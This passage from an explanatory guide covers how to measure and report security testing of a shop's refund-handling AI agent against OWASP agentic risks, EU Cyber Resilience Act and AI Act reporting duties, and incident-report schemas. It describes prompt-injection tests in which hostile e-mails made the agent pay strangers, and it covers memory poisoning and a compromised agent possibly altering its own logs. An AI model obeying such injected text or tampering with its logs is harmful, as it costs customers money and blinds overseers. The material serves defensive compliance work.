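A single score helps a company with 200 agents choose which reports to read, since its board cannot discuss all 200 at a meeting. If the formula is published, others can see how much weight each issue gets, which they cannot do when an executive weighs a list of issues in private. A manager who has to report the same score every quarter is also less able to pick whichever figure looks best.

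The strongest objection to a score is that it can improve while the problem that matters goes unaddressed. If the director sets a target of 50, the shop can go from 49 to 52 by replacing the exposed token, while customers continue to take other people's refunds. A company should therefore use the score only to sort its agents, calculate it the same way for all of them, and never let it override an open Critical issue.

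For a single agent, a short list of figures is better because each one supports a decision. The shop's summary could fit on half a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Open issues | 1 Critical, 2 High, 2 Medium |
| Most serious | Customers can take refunds on other people's orders; 90% of attempts worked |
| Prompt injection | 12 of 200 hostile e-mails produced a payment to a stranger |
| Possible loss | Up to $500 per false refund; $640 to $64,400 a year, depending on the number of attacks |
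| Release | No new version until the ownership check works |
| Restrict | Refunds only to the card that paid for the order |
| Fund | Repair of the orchestrator |
| Accept | The remaining injection risk for 30 days, with the head of support responsible |
| Basis | Eight components, findings merged by repair, 40 e-mails sent five times each, model version and test date |

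## Evidence for compliance and audit

A compliance officer gets the same five issues as the shop's engineers and its director, but asks different questions about them: whether anyone tested each requirement, what evidence there is, who accepted the remaining risk, and whether the shop has to report anything to an authority.

A requirement is a rule that the agent must meet, and it may come from a law, a contract, a standard or an organization's own policy. For example, an organization could turn OWASP's ten agentic risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, into ten requirements.

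| Risk the agent must resist | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijacking | Failed | 12 of 200 hostile e-mails produced a refund |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Failed | The same refunds; a database command typed into the chat |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Failed | Refunds on other people's orders; an exposed token |
| ASI04 Supply-chain flaws | Passed | No library matched a public record of a flaw |
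| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Passed | 60 attempts to run code, none successful |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | Failed | A planted note produced a refund; one customer saw another's notes |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Not applicable | The agent works alone |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Not tested | None |
| ASI09 Exploitation of people's trust in the agent | Not tested | None |
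| ASI10 Rogue agents | Not tested | None |

Requirement coverage is the share of applicable requirements that the assessment tested:

Requirement coverage = requirements tested / requirements that apply = 6/9 = 67%

Coverage doesn't measure whether the agent passed, and it failed four of the six tests. The shop could also raise coverage to 100% simply by marking the three untested requirements as "not applicable". The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, usefully requires a manufacturer that treats a requirement as not applicable to include a clear justification in the product's technical documentation, according to its text on EUR-Lex.

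"Tested" also needs a definition, since a single hostile e-mail would technically count as testing ASI01. Because attacks on agents often fail by chance, a reported pass should include the number of attempts and the entry points the testers used.

### One issue under several requirements

The injection issue violates three of the requirements because a stranger's text changes the agent's goal, causes the agent to misuse the refund tool, and can enter through memory.

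| Issue | Findings | ASI01 | ASI02 | ASI03 | ASI06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text obeyed | 12 | × | × | | × |
| Missing ownership check | 3 | | | × | |
| SQL injection | 2 | | × | | |
| Memory shared between customers | 2 | | | | × |
| Exposed token | 1 | | | × | |
| Issues under each requirement | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Findings under each requirement | 20 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 14 |

The issue counts in the second-to-last row add up to seven, although the agent has five issues. If every finding carries all the labels of its issue, the finding counts add up to 44 instead of 20.

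Findings per requirement = findings counted under all requirements / requirements tested = 44/6 = 7.3

Most of that 7.3 comes from the 12 injection findings, which count three times each. The same calculation with issues instead of findings gives 7/6, or about 1.2. This is the better figure because it doesn't grow when testers reword an e-mail. Neither number can replace the total of five issues.

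Counting by requirement also changes how much the shop's repairs appear to achieve. Fixing the prompt injection issue would improve the agent more than any other repair, but only ASI01 would change from failed to passed. ASI02 would still fail because of the SQL injection, and ASI06 because of the shared memory.

### Overdue fixes and accepted exceptions

Suppose the shop allows 10 days to fix a High issue and 30 days to fix a Medium one. An auditor visits on day 12, when the engineers have closed the ownership check issue and four issues remain open.

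| Open issue | Deadline | Status on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Day 10 | Two days overdue |
| Untrusted text obeyed | Day 10 | Exception until day 30 |
| Memory shared between customers | Day 30 | On time |
| Exposed token | Day 30 | On time |

An accepted exception is a recorded decision to leave an issue open past its deadline. It should name the person who accepted the risk and give the reason, any temporary protection and the end date. For the injection issue, the head of support accepted the risk because the work on memory was unfinished. The temporary protection is a rule that refunds go only to the original card, and the exception ends on day 30.

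Overdue share = open issues past their deadline with no valid exception / open issues = 1/4 = 25%

Exception share = open issues with a valid exception / open issues = 1/4 = 25%

A report should give both shares, because an exception makes an issue no longer count as overdue even though nobody has repaired it. Without the current exception, half the open issues would be overdue. With another exception for the SQL injection, none would be. An auditor should also ask how many issues have passed their original deadline (here two) and how often the shop has renewed each exception.

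A manager's signature accepting a risk may not be enough where the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies. The European Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers must judge risk against the level of security the act requires, regardless of their own tolerance for risk or the cost of a repair. If the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. A company that sold the shop's agent as a product might have to stop the agent from paying refunds without approval because of the risk of prompt injection.

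### Mapping findings to frameworks

Customers, auditors and regulators use different frameworks, so a compliance team often has to sort the same findings several ways.

| Framework | What it lists | How the stranger's e-mail fits |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | Types of risk | An example of goal hijacking (ASI01) |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use against AI systems | An example of prompt injection |
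| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Activities for an organization, under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage | Evidence that the shop tests its agent, and a risk it must manage |
| AIUC-1 | Requirements for certifying AI agents | Evidence for the requirements on resisting attacks |

The same test result can count as different evidence under different frameworks. Under OWASP's list, the test in which the shop's agent gave a stranger a refund shows that the agent failed, while under NIST's Measure heading it shows that the shop was checking for flaws, as it should. A report that counted every finding mapped to Measure as a violation would make companies that test more look worse.

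HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes and security tests, now automates some of this sorting. Gautam's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* describes how HackerOne's reports classify findings under OWASP's lists for language models and for agents, and cross-reference accepted findings to frameworks such as NIST's and MITRE ATLAS. This replaces spreadsheets in which security and compliance staff match findings to requirements by hand. It should also make the matches more consistent, though not necessarily correct.

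Gautam says the mapping is not a certification and doesn't guarantee compliance. It also leaves out tests that found nothing, so the shop needs both its test list and its findings list to calculate requirement coverage.

### What the frameworks leave out

A company could meet every requirement in a framework and still be exposed to threats that the framework doesn't mention. To measure this gap, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 a direct and specific defence. The paper counted a threat as covered if it scored at least 2.

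| Framework | Threats covered (2 or 3) | Specific defence (3) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% | Not given |

OWASP's initiative, which includes the ten-risk list, ranked first by covering 65.3% of the 193 threats, but most of that coverage was indirect. It gave a specific defence for 28 threats, moderate guidance for 98 and almost none for 67. Five threats, including data leaks through certain planning methods, scored 1 under all 16 frameworks. Non-determinism had the weakest coverage of any category on average, because most of the frameworks are based on the assumption that software behaves predictably.

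The percentages depend heavily on how Nguyen and colleagues divided up the threats. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, then had a certified specialist do a first review. The final list has 34 items on non-determinism and only seven on injection. Injection therefore makes up under 4% of a framework's coverage, although the shop worries about it most.

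The paper's abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any category, but its results contradict this. OWASP's average score for memory poisoning is 2.12, and an average above 2 on this scale requires more than half the items to score at least 2. The threats are plausible possibilities, which Nguyen and colleagues say need not correspond to confirmed flaws in any product. Many concern groups of agents, so they don't apply to the shop's single agent.

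The 65.3% is therefore not the share of the shop's risk that OWASP's list covers. The study still gives good reason to distrust a report in which every requirement passed, because that result means only that the agent passed particular tests for the risks on one list. A compliance report should name the framework and its version, and list any threats the assessors considered important but the framework leaves out.

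### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, according to the *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that this duty covers products already on the market before December 2027. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, adds that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product but isn't retroactive.

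The shop most likely has no such duty for its own agent. The act covers products supplied to users, and Orrick says software that runs remotely usually falls outside it. That changes if the shop packages the agent and sells it to other shops to install themselves, because the shop is then a manufacturer.

A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The testers' 12 refunds don't count, because the shop had agreed to the test. The duty to report doesn't depend on severity or attack success rate. A single real theft requires a report even if the attack works only once in a thousand tries, but a CVSS score of 10 alone does not.

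The European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the reporting deadlines. Suppose the shop learns of a real theft on day 0 and, as before, limits refunds to the original card on day 2 and gets a clean retest on day 18.

| Report | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Day 1 |
| Notification, with the general nature of the flaw and any measures taken | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Day 3 |
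| Final report, with severity, impact and details of the repair | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Day 16 |

The card rule is a mitigating measure, so the final report is due two days before the engineers know whether their repair works. The shop would have to report that the retest was still under way. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

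Companies can easily disagree with a regulator about when they became aware. Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. By that test, a vague complaint about a missing refund would probably not be enough, while a log that shows the stranger's card number would be. The guide also reports that the official reporting platform opened without a field for when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The shop should therefore record when it received the first sign, who assessed it and when that person was reasonably sure.

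From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, including open-source maintainers, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The injection flaw is in the open-source orchestrator, so the agent's seller would have to report it to that project.

Other laws may apply to the same event. Orrick points to overlaps with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which generally gives an organization 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. That deadline could make the shop's Medium issue the urgent one. If the shared memory shows one customer's notes to another, the shop may have to report a breach even though nobody attacked it and it sells no software.

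### Rules that set numbers and rules that set a process

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, but an agent that answers questions about orders would probably not qualify. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, means the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Annex I). Gautam's article still gives August 2026. A report that cites a law should therefore include when someone last checked the date the law applies from.

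The same evidence can sometimes serve both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system that is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply separately.

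In the United States, NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems in August 2025, including overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's general catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. An assessor using an overlay checks whether its controls exist and work, for example whether the agent has only the permissions it needs.

| Rule | Numbers | Process |
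|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 24 hours, 72 hours, 14 days or one month | Describe the flaw or incident and the response |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product security | Support for at least five years in most cases; documents kept for at least ten | Assess risks, test regularly, handle vulnerabilities |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs kept for at least six months | Reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity |
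| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No security threshold | Govern, map, measure and manage risks |
| NIST's proposed overlays | No attack success rate | Select, apply and check controls |

Most numbers in these laws are periods of time. None of the rules sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum security score. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest by defining risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its likelihood, but the definition has no scale or limit. The Act also requires the final report to describe a flaw's severity, though its article on reporting doesn't name a scoring system.

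A company can still use its measurements as evidence. An authority learns much more from "12 successes in 200 attempts before the repair, none in 299 afterwards" than from "we test for prompt injection". But Orrick says manufacturers may not simply repeat the same tests at intervals, and must review whether new threats require new ones. A fixed set of hostile e-mails would not satisfy this duty on its own.

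### Vulnerability reports and incident reports

A vulnerability report describes a flaw, while an incident report describes something that happened.

| | Vulnerability report | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Outside text sits beside the shop's instructions in the prompt | The agent paid $80 to a stranger on a certain day |
| Main evidence | Steps to repeat the attack, success rate, affected versions | Logs from that day, the loss, the people affected |
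| Work that follows | Repair the flaw and retest | Contain the harm and find the cause |

Neither count can be calculated from the other. If criminals use the injection flaw for 400 thefts, the shop has one vulnerability and up to 400 incidents. If a thief combines the injection with the missing ownership check, one incident involves two vulnerabilities. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that an incident can arise from how components interact even when each works as intended, so an investigation may find no faulty component.

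Laws differ on whether an incident must have caused harm to be reportable. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an incident can be severe if it is capable of damaging a product's ability to protect important data or functions. Article 73 of the AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported only if they led to a kind of harm listed in the act, such as serious harm to health or property. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that a compromised agent falls outside Article 73 unless the compromise leads to such harm. Their examples include EchoLeak, a prompt injection against a commercial assistant that required no click from the user. They give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, which is before most of the requirements for high-risk systems apply.

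Their paper, published in September 2026, draws on input from 23 experts to propose what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Several of the entries come in pairs:

| What the design allowed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Possible level of autonomy | Autonomy at the time of the incident |
| Available tools and their versions | Tools called, with the inputs and responses |
| Planned agents and their roles | Agents that ran and what they did |

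An investigator can use a difference within a pair to decide where to look. Suppose the design required an employee to approve refunds above $100, but someone had switched off this requirement for a busy weekend. If a thief obtained a larger refund that weekend, a record of the design alone would wrongly suggest that an employee had approved it.

The proposed report also contains the agent's messages and reasoning, everything it read from and wrote to memory, and the chain of people and agents that passed on the task. The engineers' finding record has some of this, but it describes a test they can repeat. In a real attack, the hostile text may exist only briefly in the model's input, so the shop can't recover the text afterward unless it was already saving that input.

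Logs need to be kept long enough to trace an incident to its cause. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce logs, which must be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify fields for tool calls or changes to memory. An attacker could plant a note in an agent's memory in January that causes a refund in August. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have a record of the refund but not of how the note got there.

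More logging also creates risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose trade secrets or other confidential information in a report. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs. They therefore distinguish between the evidence a company stores and the smaller part it discloses, and recommend tamper-resistant storage. For public reports, they prefer broad categories to free text, because a detailed story can identify the people or companies involved.

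The entry in their scheme for the agent's authentication tokens needs particular care. An investigator needs to know which token gave access to the refund tool, but anyone who obtained a report containing a working token could use that token. A fingerprint of the token would identify it without giving access. Pustozerova and colleagues call the scheme preliminary, and researchers still have to work out which entries should be mandatory.
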